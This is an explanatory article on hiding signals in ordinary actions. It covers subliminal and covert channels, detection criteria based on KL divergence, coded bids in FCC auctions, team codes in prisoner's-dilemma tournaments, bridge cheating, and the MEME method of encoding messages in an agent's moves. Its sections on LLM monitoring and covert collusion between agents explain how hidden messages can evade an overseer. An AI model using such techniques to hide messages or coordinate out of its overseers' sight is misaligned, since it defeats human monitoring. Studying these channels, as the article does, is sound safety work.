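# Hidden signals in ordinary-looking actions: steganography in sequential games and agent transcripts

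## What does it mean to hide a signal in an ordinary action?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not realise there is a message. Familiar examples use objects, such as a letter with invisible ink between the lines or a photograph with altered pixels, but an action can also hide a message. Suppose that a chess player has two equally good moves, and has agreed beforehand with a partner in the audience that the first means "yes" and the second means "no". If the player makes the second, the partner learns that the answer is "no", while an arbiter who reviews the game record sees only a sound move in a normal game. The player has sent one bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

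The player in this example is the sender and the partner is the receiver. The game is the cover, the ordinary activity or text in which the sender hides a message. The answer "no" is the payload, the hidden message. The arbiter is the overseer, the party that inspects the output, called the "warden" in older literature. A passive overseer only reads the output, while an active one can also change or block it. Sender and receiver may share a key, secret information that the overseer lacks.

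The same terms apply when the sender is a program. The cover can be a game-playing agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of situations and actions in one play of the game. It can also be the transcript of what a language-model agent wrote and did, where the agent is a program that carries out tasks by generating text and calling other software.

### Prisoners, missiles and a computer bill

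The standard story about hidden signals comes from a 1984 paper by Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories. Two accomplices in widely separated prison cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages through trustees who work for him, provided he can read everything. He allows this because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered message as genuine. The prisoners accept because they need to plan, but they insist on a way to check that each message is authentic. They must then hide their planning in messages that contain nothing objectionable. In later versions, the warden is usually passive. In the version that *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) adopts, he only watches, and he moves the pair to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message.

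The prisoners stand in for a problem in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures, numbers that prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The signatures turned out to have room for hidden bits. The earliest signature schemes had room for only a couple, but ten would be enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos.

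*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a one-bit version that works just like the two chess moves. The sender has two secret encryption keys, and a single public key decrypts the result of either one to the same message. The inspector decrypts it, finds the message he expected and concludes that it contains nothing else, which is strictly true. The receiver knows both secret keys and checks which one the sender used. The first stands for 0 and the second for 1.

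Hiding bits can reduce a message's protection against forgery, depending on the scheme. In Simmons's first design, each hidden bit removed one bit of that protection. Signature schemes that use random numbers leave more room for hidden bits. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a fresh random number *r* for each message *m* and computes two numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy *m* = *ux* + *ry* in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face), where *u* is the secret signing key. Simmons replaced *r* with the payload. Anybody can still verify the signature, and a receiver who knows *u* can solve the equation for the payload. The hidden message can then be as long as the open one.

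Butler Lampson had described a related problem in shared computers a decade earlier. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data, and asked how to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are closed off, the service can encode data in the amount of its bill, a copy of which must go to the owner. It can also vary its mix of calculation and disk use while a second program on the same machine measures the changes in the system's speed. This method is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get information through reliably however small the effect on the machine, provided it is not zero.

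Lampson called the second route a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all". He considered the bill a "legitimate" channel that the service misuses. A chess move is closer to the bill, since the player has to make some move anyway. The term "covert channel" has since come to be used more loosely. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which restates Lampson's problem for agents that learn, treats the bill as a covert channel too. It adds that a single leaked bit can cause most of the damage if the two agents choose well which fact it reveals.

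### Measuring uncertainty and information

Two quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory make "how much got through" precise. The first is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Tails is surprising and carries 3.3 bits, but it is rare. Heads is common and carries only 0.15 bits.

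The same calculation applies to an agent's next action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the entropy of those probabilities is the action entropy. A player who chooses two good moves equally often has an action entropy of one bit. If the player instead chooses one of them nine times in ten, the action entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and the player cannot send more than that per move, on average, without changing how often they choose each move. The capacity, which is the most bits a sender can reliably convey per action or per game, depends on the action entropy.

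Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Let X be the player's answer, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, and Y the move as the partner reads it. If the partner always reads the move correctly, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the partner misreads one move in twenty, about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.71 bits. An arbiter who has no idea which move means "yes" is as uncertain after seeing the move as before, so for him the mutual information is zero.

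### When is a message perfectly hidden?

That the arbiter cannot read the answer does not mean that he cannot tell there is one. Cachin treated this second matter as a problem of statistical testing. The overseer sees an output and has to decide between two explanations, that it is an innocent cover or that it carries a payload. Each explanation comes with a probability distribution over outputs, P_C for innocent covers and P_S for covers with a payload. Cachin measured the difference between them by their relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

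D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When it is zero, the hiding is perfect, and the overseer can do no better than guess, no matter what test he runs or how much computing power he has.

Without a payload, the player with the favourite move chooses it 90% of the time and the other move 10%. If the player starts sending evenly mixed answers, each move comes up 50% of the time, and the divergence is 0.53 bits per move. No single move gives the player away, but over a long record, an overseer who keeps the rate of false accusations fixed can roughly halve the chance of missing the signal with every two further moves. A player who had always chosen evenly between the two moves could send the same answers with zero divergence.

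"Almost perfect" means that the divergence is at most some small number ε. Cachin showed that an overseer who never accuses an innocent sender must then miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε, which is more than 99% for ε = 0.01. This guarantee weakens as moves accumulate, because the divergences of independent moves add up. A thousand moves at 0.01 each give a total of 10, and the guaranteed chance of escaping notice falls to about one in a thousand. In 2002, Nicholas Hopper and colleagues set out a second, weaker standard, which allows the distributions to differ as long as no test that runs in a reasonable time can find the difference.

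A shared key can also hide the signal when one answer is more common than the other. Suppose the honest answer is "yes" four times in five. A player who had been choosing evenly between two moves would start to favour the "yes" move, and an observer could see this in the record. If the player and partner share a list of random bits, the player can swap the meanings of the two moves whenever the next bit is 1. Both moves are then equally likely whatever the answers are, and the partner uses the list to undo the swap. This is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random bit only once, and Cachin gives it as his simplest example of perfect hiding.

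The random list also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system's security must depend only on its keys, with everything else assumed public. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces the rule to an 1883 article on military cryptography by the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs. Shannon stated it as "the enemy knows the system". The bare agreement that the first move means "yes" breaks the rule, since an arbiter who hears of it can read every answer. With the random list, however, an arbiter who knows the whole method but hasn't seen the list learns nothing about the answers.

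This distinction is less clear for agents that learn together. Schroeder de Witt observes that chance events in training determine which of many equally good conventions such agents adopt, and that an outsider who cannot rerun the training generally cannot reproduce the result. Such a convention partly serves as a key, although nobody chose it. It is less secure than a random list because an overseer who obtains a copy of the receiver also obtains the convention.

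Cachin's criterion depends entirely on P_C, the distribution of innocent covers, and he acknowledged the difficulty. By his definition, a one-time pad hides a message perfectly if random bits are the normal traffic, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. Nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing, whereas a generative model draws each word from explicit probabilities. Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes how this brought perfect hiding, long a theoretical curiosity, within practical reach. A game agent with a known policy offers the same opportunity because the probabilities of its actions are also known.

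An overseer who knows how one model samples still does not know what innocent output looks like in general. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. To collect innocent samples of it, an overseer would first have to separate them from steganographic ones, which he cannot do. They therefore define steganography by its use. A receiver and a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code, try the same task with and without the text. The "steganographic gap" is the receiver's gain from the text minus the sentinel's. If the text raises the receiver's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is 20. This definition does not require P_C, but the result depends on the sentinel and the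 task, and a payload unrelated to the task would leave no gap.

### Encryption, watermarks and costly signals

Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* that censors can recognise and block encrypted traffic, which is one reason to hide the message's existence too. A sender can easily do both by encrypting the message and then hiding the result.

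A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies the source of an output and carries no other message. Watermarking and steganography use many of the same techniques but have different aims. For text from language models, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) says that watermarking focuses on robustness and steganography on secrecy. A photographer may accept a mark that everyone knows about if it survives cropping and compression, while a prisoner may accept a hidden message that photocopying would destroy, as long as nobody notices it.

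Economists and biologists also speak of "signalling" when somebody openly gives something up in order to be believed. A manufacturer that offers a ten-year warranty tells buyers that its machines are reliable, and they believe it because the offer would ruin a maker of bad machines. The manufacturer wants everyone to notice the offer. A hidden signal instead gets its meaning from prior agreement, and any sacrifice it requires is only a drawback. A chess player who picks a visibly worse move to say "no" weakens their position and gives the arbiter a reason to ask questions.

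### What a hidden signal needs

To hide a signal, a sender first needs more than one acceptable output to choose from. A player with only one acceptable move can't signal without playing badly. In Cachin's example, the sender would ordinarily pick at random from a set of images that look identical to the eye, so picking according to the payload instead changes nothing a viewer could see. Lampson proposed limiting this choice in the bill a service issues. Tightly restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and if the customer calculates the amount and the service can only accept or refuse the job, the service no longer chooses the amount. Canonicalization applies the same idea to actions and text by replacing all outputs that do the same thing with one fixed representative.

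Sender and receiver also need a shared way of reading the choice, but it can be arbitrary. The chess players could equally well use the first move to mean no. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) summarises the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In these games, a sender sees some state of the world and emits a signal, and a receiver acts on the signal alone. Any convention that both follow is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by being the only one to depart from it.

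Finally, the choice has to reach the receiver intact. If the partner learns only the result of the game, the moves convey nothing beyond what the result reveals. An active overseer can exploit this by paraphrasing the text before the receiver sees it. American postal censors did this by hand during the Second World War. One of them changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

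## Have people signalled through legal moves in games and auctions?

The chess code was an invented example, but there are well-documented cases of people sending messages in much the same way in government auctions, a computer tournament and professional bridge.

### Market numbers in the last three digits

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. In an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, it sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. All the licences stayed open for bidding until a round passed without a new bid, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum. Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a company could use the last three digits to write a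 market number while hardly changing the price.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, reconstruct how US West used the final digits of its bids against a rival, McLeod. Both companies wanted Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood since round 24. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and then bid for Rochester again. US West responded by bidding $62,378 for Marshalltown, which McLeod also held, and raising its own bid for Rochester. McLeod recovered Marshalltown but gave up Rochester.

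The two companies needed no prior agreement, because the FCC's public list of market numbers served as the codebook. The code had no secret key, in the sense of Kerckhoffs's principle, so the FCC could read the bids as easily as McLeod could.

The practice led to a legal case after a bidder who had received such signals complained. High Plains Wireless was bidding for both Lubbock (market 264) and Amarillo (market 013) in Texas, while Mercury PCS wanted only Lubbock. The Department of Justice alleged in *United States of America v. Mercury PCS II, L.L.C* (1998) that Mercury attached Amarillo's number to its Lubbock bids, then began bidding for Amarillo with Lubbock's number attached. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock, although it was willing to pay more, and Mercury then stopped bidding for Amarillo.

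The FCC proposed a $650,000 fine in *Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997), but later dropped it because bidders had not had sufficient notice of the rule, according to Cramton and Schwartz's slides *Collusive Bidding*. The Justice Department sued Mercury and two other firms in November 1998. In *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), the department's antitrust chief called the coded invitations "as clear and unmistakable as those traditionally made in person or by phone". The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998) that the firms settled without admitting or denying guilt.

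To find out how common such signals were, Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for cases in which a company that had just lost a licence to a rival promptly bid on something the rival held. They checked the candidates by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, some over several rounds and markets. The bids in 23 bouts included market numbers, and in 12 of those bouts the signaller soon won the licence it wanted. It also won in 7 of the 14 bouts without market numbers, so the numbers made the threat more explicit but not noticeably more effective. Only six of the 153 registered bidders started more than one bout, but these six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

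The effect on prices is harder to establish. Cramton and Schwartz first estimated the lost revenue by working out what the licences won through signalling would otherwise have cost. The loss was between $12 million and $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They did not trust this small figure, because companies signalled mainly where a rival was already driving up the price, and because a threat can keep prices down without being carried out.

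They therefore also compared bidders. On the two licences in each market that were open to companies of any size, the six signallers paid $3.06 per inhabitant, 31% less than the $4.41 the others paid, after adjustment for differences between markets. On the third licence, which the FCC reserved for smaller firms, the gap was 16%. The signals may not explain all of this, since the six companies could have differed from the rest in other ways.

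The FCC responded by taking away bidders' free choice of digits. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe "click box" bidding, which the FCC has used since its sixteenth auction. In two of the auctions they studied, bidders chose from a menu of nine amounts, starting at the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of about 10%. Lampson proposed the same remedy for the computer bill. A choice among nine amounts can carry just over 3 bits, compared with almost 10 for three free digits. The menu also makes each bit more expensive. On a $300,000 licence, a market number adds less than $1,000 to the bid, while one step up the menu adds about $30,000.

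In a 1995–96 auction where bidders could choose their own amounts, 51% of bids were at the minimum. In the two auctions that limited bidders to nine-step menus, about 99% were, so the amount of a bid had an entropy of at most roughly 0.12 bits.

The menu did not restrict which licence a company bid on, and that choice can carry a message too. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had long held the high bid. T-Mobile immediately took back Hawaii and bid on Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile made no other bid during the auction. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

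In 2008, the FCC went further and hid the bidders' names until the auction closed, so a company could no longer be sure whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo, using their strictest definition, counted 17 apparent cases of retaliation in that auction, compared with 38 in the 2006 auction. They caution that the two auctions differed in their companies and licences as well as their rules.

### Seven opening moves in the prisoner's dilemma

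In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the iterated version. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

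A rerun in 2004 added noise that sometimes reversed a program's chosen move. The organisers also invited researchers to enter more than one program, and a team from the University of Southampton entered programs that helped each other, as Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began every game with a fixed sequence that identified it as either a team leader or an ordinary member. A member that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Members cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders. A leader that met an outsider offered cooperation twice and then played tit-for-tat.

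The opening was worth playing because a leader that recognised a member could score more by exploiting it than by cooperating. In a 200-round game without noise, the length used in the team's own experiments, two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each. A leader that spends seven rounds on the opening and exploits a member for the other 193 earns at least 193 × 5 = 965 points, even if it scores nothing during the opening, so recognition gains it at least 365 points.

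Against a stranger, the leader loses points by playing the opening and gains nothing in return. If the stranger is forgiving and cooperates as soon as the opening ends, the leader loses at most 7 × 3 = 21 points. The gain from meeting one member therefore offsets the loss from playing the opening against 17 such strangers. If the stranger instead answers a single defection by defecting for good, the leader gets about 1 point per round instead of 3 and loses nearly 390 more points over the rest of the game.

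The member scores nothing in those 193 rounds. Together, the two programs earn 5 points per round, instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated. The team accepts this loss because the program with the highest individual score wins the tournament.

A longer opening takes more rounds but is harder to produce by accident. With *L* moves and two code words, the chance that a random opening matches neither is 1 − 2/2^*L*, or 75% for three moves and 98% for seven. In the team's simulations without noise, about seven moves worked best.

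Noise makes long openings less reliable, because both programs must play every move of the opening correctly. If each move goes wrong with probability γ, the chance of mutual recognition with an opening of *L* moves is (1 − γ)^(2*L*). When one move in ten goes wrong, this chance is only 23% for seven moves. The best plain opening at that error rate was three moves long, with a 53% chance of recognition.

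Rogers and colleagues then used error-correcting codes, the kind Lampson had in mind for noisy channels. In the 2004 tournament, they used a Hamming code, which adds three check moves to a four-move code word so that the receiver can correct any single error among the seven. This raises the chance of recognition to 72%. A 15-move code that corrects up to three errors raises it to 89% and did best in simulations despite its length. With five team programs among 18 others, the leader outscored an ordinary tit-for-tat program by 22%, compared with 14% for the plain three-move opening.

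A leader program from Southampton won the 2004 tournament, scoring 13% more than its best rival. According to a press report reproduced in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, 60 of the 223 entries were from Southampton, but Rogers and colleagues say they entered four teams of 28.

The rules allowed teams, and the researchers explained their method to the press, so no one had to expose this code. For the 2005 tournament, the organisers limited each institution to 20 entries. More researchers were entering teams by then, and Southampton won the noisy contest again, this time by 5%.

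Other researchers proposed eliminating low-scoring programs between rounds to deprive a leader of its helpers. This was moderately effective without noise. With noise, Rogers and colleagues found that the helpers gained more from cooperating with each other than they lost to the leader, so they scored too well to be good targets. When Rogers and colleagues simulated repeatedly removing the program with the lowest cumulative score, teams of three or more won every time.

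### Boards and cards at the bridge table

In bridge, two partners play against another pair. Partners may tell each other about their cards only through their bids and the cards they play, and their opponents are entitled to know the agreed meanings of both. At top events, a screen across the table keeps partners from seeing each other.

Rumours of cheating in bridge had circulated for years when the Norwegian player Boye Brogeland hinted at an accusation online in August 2015, a week after losing at a major championship (Colapinto, 2016, *Some Very Dirty Tricks*). He suspected his former teammates Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz. Experts searched filmed matches and found enough evidence to accuse four pairs of world champions, according to The Spectator's *Bridge* (2018).

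In the code attributed to Fisher and Schwartz, a player requested a suit for the opening lead by where he placed the board, a flat holder for the dealt cards that lies on the table. The opening lead is the first card a defender plays, and the defender must choose it before seeing anyone else's hand. *Professional bridge has a cheating problem*, a blog post that quotes the New Yorker's account, says that when the pair were defending, they became "wildly inconsistent" about who removed the bidding tray and where the board ended up. Placing the board in the middle, pushed to the far side, meant a spade, and placing it on the right meant a heart. Other positions meant a diamond, a club or no preference.

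Outsiders could test this using records of top matches. According to *The History of Cheating in Bridge (Part 4)*, organisers increasingly filmed the matches, and live internet broadcasts recorded every bid and play. An analyst can note the position of the board on each deal, then check the cards of the player who put it there to see whether that player would have wanted the suit it supposedly signalled. Deals on which the pair were not defending provide a comparison, because the signal would have been useless on them.

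The hard part is ruling out chance. Suppose a simpler code uses two equally common positions, and analysts try to predict the position from the cards on each of 20 deals. Guessing would get at least 18 right about once in 5,000 attempts. But if the analysts tried 1,000 unrelated codes on the same deals, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one fitted that well by luck. To avoid this, they need to settle on a code first and then test it on deals they did not use to find it.

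This problem mattered in the case of Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, then the world's top-ranked pair. Their accusers said they signalled to each other by placing cards vertically or horizontally on the table. In July 2016, the European Bridge League's *EBL Disciplinary Commission Decision F/N* (2016) banned them for life from playing together and for five years from the League's events. They appealed, and in *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled in their favour.

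*CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018), from the European Bridge League, quotes the majority's conclusion that the code "has not been proven to its comfortable satisfaction". The majority added that this did not make the players innocent. The bridge site Neapolitan Club reports that the vote was two to one and that the majority considered the statistics on card placement unreliable. The site concluded that leagues would now need other evidence too, and that the European league would have to revise its disciplinary code. A rule fixing the position of every board and card, a physical form of canonicalization, would avoid the question of proof because players could no longer choose where to place them.

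### Who made the codes, and what they carried

| | Auction bids | Prisoner's dilemma | Bridge (as alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the code | Nobody in advance; bidders used the FCC's numbering | One team, which wrote all the programs | The partners, in private |
| Most that one signal could carry | 8.9 bits per bid (one of 493 markets) | 1.6 bits per opening (leader, member or stranger) | 2.3 bits per deal for the board; 1 bit per card for its direction |
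| Did a single move look odd? | Often, to anyone who knew the market numbers | No, only the sequence had a meaning | No, only the pattern over many deals did |

Even in the auctions, signals were not always easy to tell from innocent bids. One company, NorthCoast, ended its bids in 011 as a signature, and 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably because bidders wanted to beat a rival by a dollar. An overseer who flagged every unusual ending would have accused many innocent bidders.

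The receiver's response was sometimes more conspicuous than the signal. A program that keeps cooperating with an opponent that has defected 100 times in a row is plainly not playing to win. But a strange decision proves little by itself. Before the video evidence emerged, Fantoni and Nunes faced a charge in Italy over one abnormal lead. According to Neapolitan Club, experts for the judge and the defence mostly agreed that the lead made technical sense, and the judge acquitted the pair in June 2015.

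### Codes that nobody caught

We know about these cases because a rival complained, a team published its method and a former teammate went public. Other codes may have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows how many, so we can't tell from these cases how often people signal this way or how often they get caught. RCR Wireless reported that Mercury, in its defence, claimed bidders had used trailing numbers "innumerable" times in earlier auctions. Mercury had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, most of the practice went unpunished.

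The search by Cramton and Schwartz has a similar gap. When a company retaliated once without a market number in its bid and its rival gave way immediately, they usually treated this as a coincidence. They acknowledged that this excluded the signals that worked fastest. They also warned that some of the apparent signalling they counted may have been accidental.

The codes that people discover are also likely to be the easiest to find. The board positions that analysts matched to the cards had fixed meanings, so each new deal added evidence. If a pair had changed the meanings from deal to deal using a memorised random list, like the chess players in the earlier example, the positions would have shown no relation to the cards. Analysts would have had to look for a pair whose leads found the right suit more often than would be expected from its own cards.

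## How much can an agent say through its actions without performing worse?

The senders in the auctions and the tournament lost money or points by signaling, and they had no general way to tell whether another code would have let them lose less. If an agent plays a game with known rules, researchers can calculate how many bits its actions can carry and how much of its score it must give up to send them. The result depends on whether the receiver sees the actions or only their effects.

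### A game with a message attached

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the process is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward R(s, a), and the process moves to a new state *s′* with probability T(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The total reward over one play is the return, and the agent usually aims for a policy with the highest expected return. In chess against a fixed opponent, the state would be the position on the board, and the return might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

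Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, attached a message to this process and called the result a Markov coding game. The sender sees a message drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. The sender then plays the process from start to finish, choosing each action based on both the state and the message. The receiver sees the whole trajectory and guesses the message. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the return plus a bonus ζ if the guess is right. A large ζ makes communication matter a lot compared with playing well. The game itself has no overseer.

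The paper's smallest example has a single step, two equally likely messages and three actions, with rewards of 4, 3 and 0. A correct guess by the receiver adds ζ to the payoff. If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver learns nothing and guesses right half the time, so the expected payoff is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender instead uses the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, the average reward falls to 3.5, but the receiver is always right, so the expected payoff is 3.5 + ζ. Signalling is therefore better when ζ is greater than 1.

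Agents that learn by trial and error may never discover this. Suppose the sender first learns to take the 4-point action every time. The receiver then has no reason to pay attention to the action, and as long as the receiver ignores it, the sender has no reason to vary it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the larger ζ is, the more they lose by staying in it.

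Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, avoids this problem in two steps. It first produces a policy that plays well but leaves choices open, then encodes messages in those choices.

### Leaving room for choice

In the first step, the agent trains without any message. Instead of the expected return alone, it maximises

E[Σ R(s, a) + α H(A|s)]

where the sum runs over the steps of the game and H(A|s) is the action entropy in state *s*. This is maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an established technique. The number α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will trade for a less predictable choice. At a temperature near zero it almost always takes the best action. As the temperature rises, actions of similar value become about equally likely, while bad ones remain rare.

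In the one-step example, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to e^(R/α) when entropy is measured with natural logarithms. At a temperature of 1, the three actions have probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%, which gives an average reward of 3.68 and an action entropy of 0.93 bits. At a temperature of 0.25, the best action has a probability of 98%, so the average reward rises to 3.98 and the entropy falls to 0.13 bits.

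### Pairing messages with actions

In the second step, which happens during play, the sender chooses actions that depend on the message while keeping the overall frequency of each action the same as in the policy. It does this with a coupling, a table that gives a probability to every pair of message and action. The table's row and column totals match the original distributions over messages and actions.

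Many tables have the right totals. To find the one that passes the most information, one can write the mutual information between message M and action A as

I(M;A) = H(M) + H(A) − H(M,A)

The message distribution fixes the first term and the policy fixes the second, so only the last term, the joint entropy of the pair, depends on the table. The best table is therefore the one with the least joint entropy, which is called the minimum entropy coupling.

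Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the policy takes action 1 three times in four and action 2 one time in four. The best table is:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "No" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The sender always takes action 1 to send "yes" and tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 1 and 2 to send "no". The message has an entropy of 1 bit, the action 0.81 bits and the pair 1.5 bits, so the action conveys about 0.31 bits of the message. Action 2 still comes up a quarter of the time. The simpler code from the chess example, with action 1 for "yes" and action 2 for "no", would convey the whole bit but double the frequency of action 2.

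If the policy takes the two actions equally often, the simpler code is the best coupling, and the action carries one bit. If the policy always takes action 1, both messages lead to the same action, so the receiver learns nothing.

In the table above, the receiver learns 0.31 bits from an action with 0.81 bits of entropy. The other half bit comes from the coin toss, which the sender needs half the time and which carries no information about the message. A longer message can use that half bit. With four equally likely messages, the sender can assign three to action 1 and the fourth to action 2. The sender then needs no coin, and the receiver learns all 0.81 bits.

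The receiver knows the policy and can construct the same table. It starts from the message distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. In the yes-or-no case, action 2 proves that the message is "no", and action 1 raises the probability of "yes" from 1/2 to 2/3. After action 1, both sides build a new table for the next move, with 2/3 and 1/3 as the row totals. If the sender takes action 1 again, the probability of "yes" rises to 8/9. The receiver's chance of guessing correctly is 75% after one move and 94% after two. The receiver never has to reply, because the sender sees the same actions and can calculate the receiver's beliefs exactly.

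Finding the best coupling is harder for large tables. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) describes the exact problem as strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Sokota and colleagues used a fast approximation whose joint entropy is never more than one bit above the minimum. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) cites a later proof that another fast approximation stays within about 0.53 bits. In a game with two actions, a move can carry at most one bit, so a one-bit guarantee is too loose to be useful, and evidence that the approximation works there has to come from experiments.

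For long messages such as images, a table with a row for every possible message would be too large to build, so MEME splits the message into blocks. At each move, it couples the action with the block the receiver is most uncertain about.

### Why the average score stays the same

Sokota and colleagues prove that this second step does not change the expected return. Suppose that play has reached state *s* after some history *h*, and let b(m) be the probability of message *m* given that history. The table ν assigns probability ν(m, a) to each pair. Averaged over messages, the sender's probability of taking action *a* is

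Σ b(m) P(a|m, h) = Σ ν(m, a) = π(a|s)

where both sums run over the messages and π is the policy from the first step. The last equality holds because the column totals of a coupling must match the policy. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so it also has the same probabilities as before. Applying this argument from the first move to the last shows that every complete trajectory is exactly as likely as it would be without a message. The return depends only on the trajectory, so its expected value is the same too.

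The result holds only on average over the messages. If action 1 in the table earns 4 points and action 2 earns 3, the policy earns 3.75 on average. A sender with the message "yes" earns 4, while one with "no" earns 3.5. If "no" came up more than the assumed half of the time, the average would fall below 3.75.

The baseline for comparison is also the policy from the first step, which may already be worse than the best policy. In this example, that policy gives up a quarter of a point by sometimes taking the second-best action. The first step can create room for messages with little or no loss in performance only where several actions are about equally good. Chess positions often have several moves that are about equally good, which is how an engine can carry a watermark in its moves.

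### Sending images through Cartpole and Pong

Sokota and colleagues tested MEME on three games to find out how much room real games leave for messages. In CodeGrid, the sender has eight steps to cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and earns 1 for arriving in time and 0 otherwise. The sender had to convey one of up to 128 possible messages, or seven bits. Only 20 routes take the minimum six steps, too few to give each of 128 messages its own route. Allowing one step backwards raises the number of successful routes to at least 316, which is more than enough.

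The comparison method paired a sender trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a bonus for correct guesses, with a receiver that always made the best possible guess. Both this method and MEME did well with 8 and 32 possible messages. With 128, the comparison method's receiver guessed the message correctly only slightly more than half the time, while MEME remained at or near the optimum for both reaching the destination and communicating the message.

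The other two games carried far longer messages. In Cartpole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and the message was a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 bits. In Pong, an early video game based on table tennis, the player moves a bat up or down, and the image was 22 × 22 pixels, or 484 bits. A receiver guessing at random would have less than one chance in 10^77 of getting even the smaller image right. Each game had only two actions, so the player had no spare action to use purely for signalling.

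At suitable temperatures, MEME transmitted every pixel correctly and achieved the maximum expected return in both games, averaged over ten runs. Because a choice between two actions carries at most one bit, the sender must have used at least 256 pushes of the cart for one image and 484 moves of the bat for the other. In Cartpole, a push in the less useful direction does little harm if the next push corrects it, which probably explains why so many pushes could carry the message with little effect on the return.

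The researchers then added actuator noise, which sometimes replaced the sender's chosen action with a random one. The receiver saw only the action the game carried out. The noise caused errors in the Cartpole image without lowering the score from its maximum, while in Pong the sender began to lose but the image stayed perfect. With a 5% chance of a random action, the damage to the Cartpole image was hard to see, and the Pong player still won about 80% of its games. At 50%, MEME could not play adequately or send a clear image in either game.

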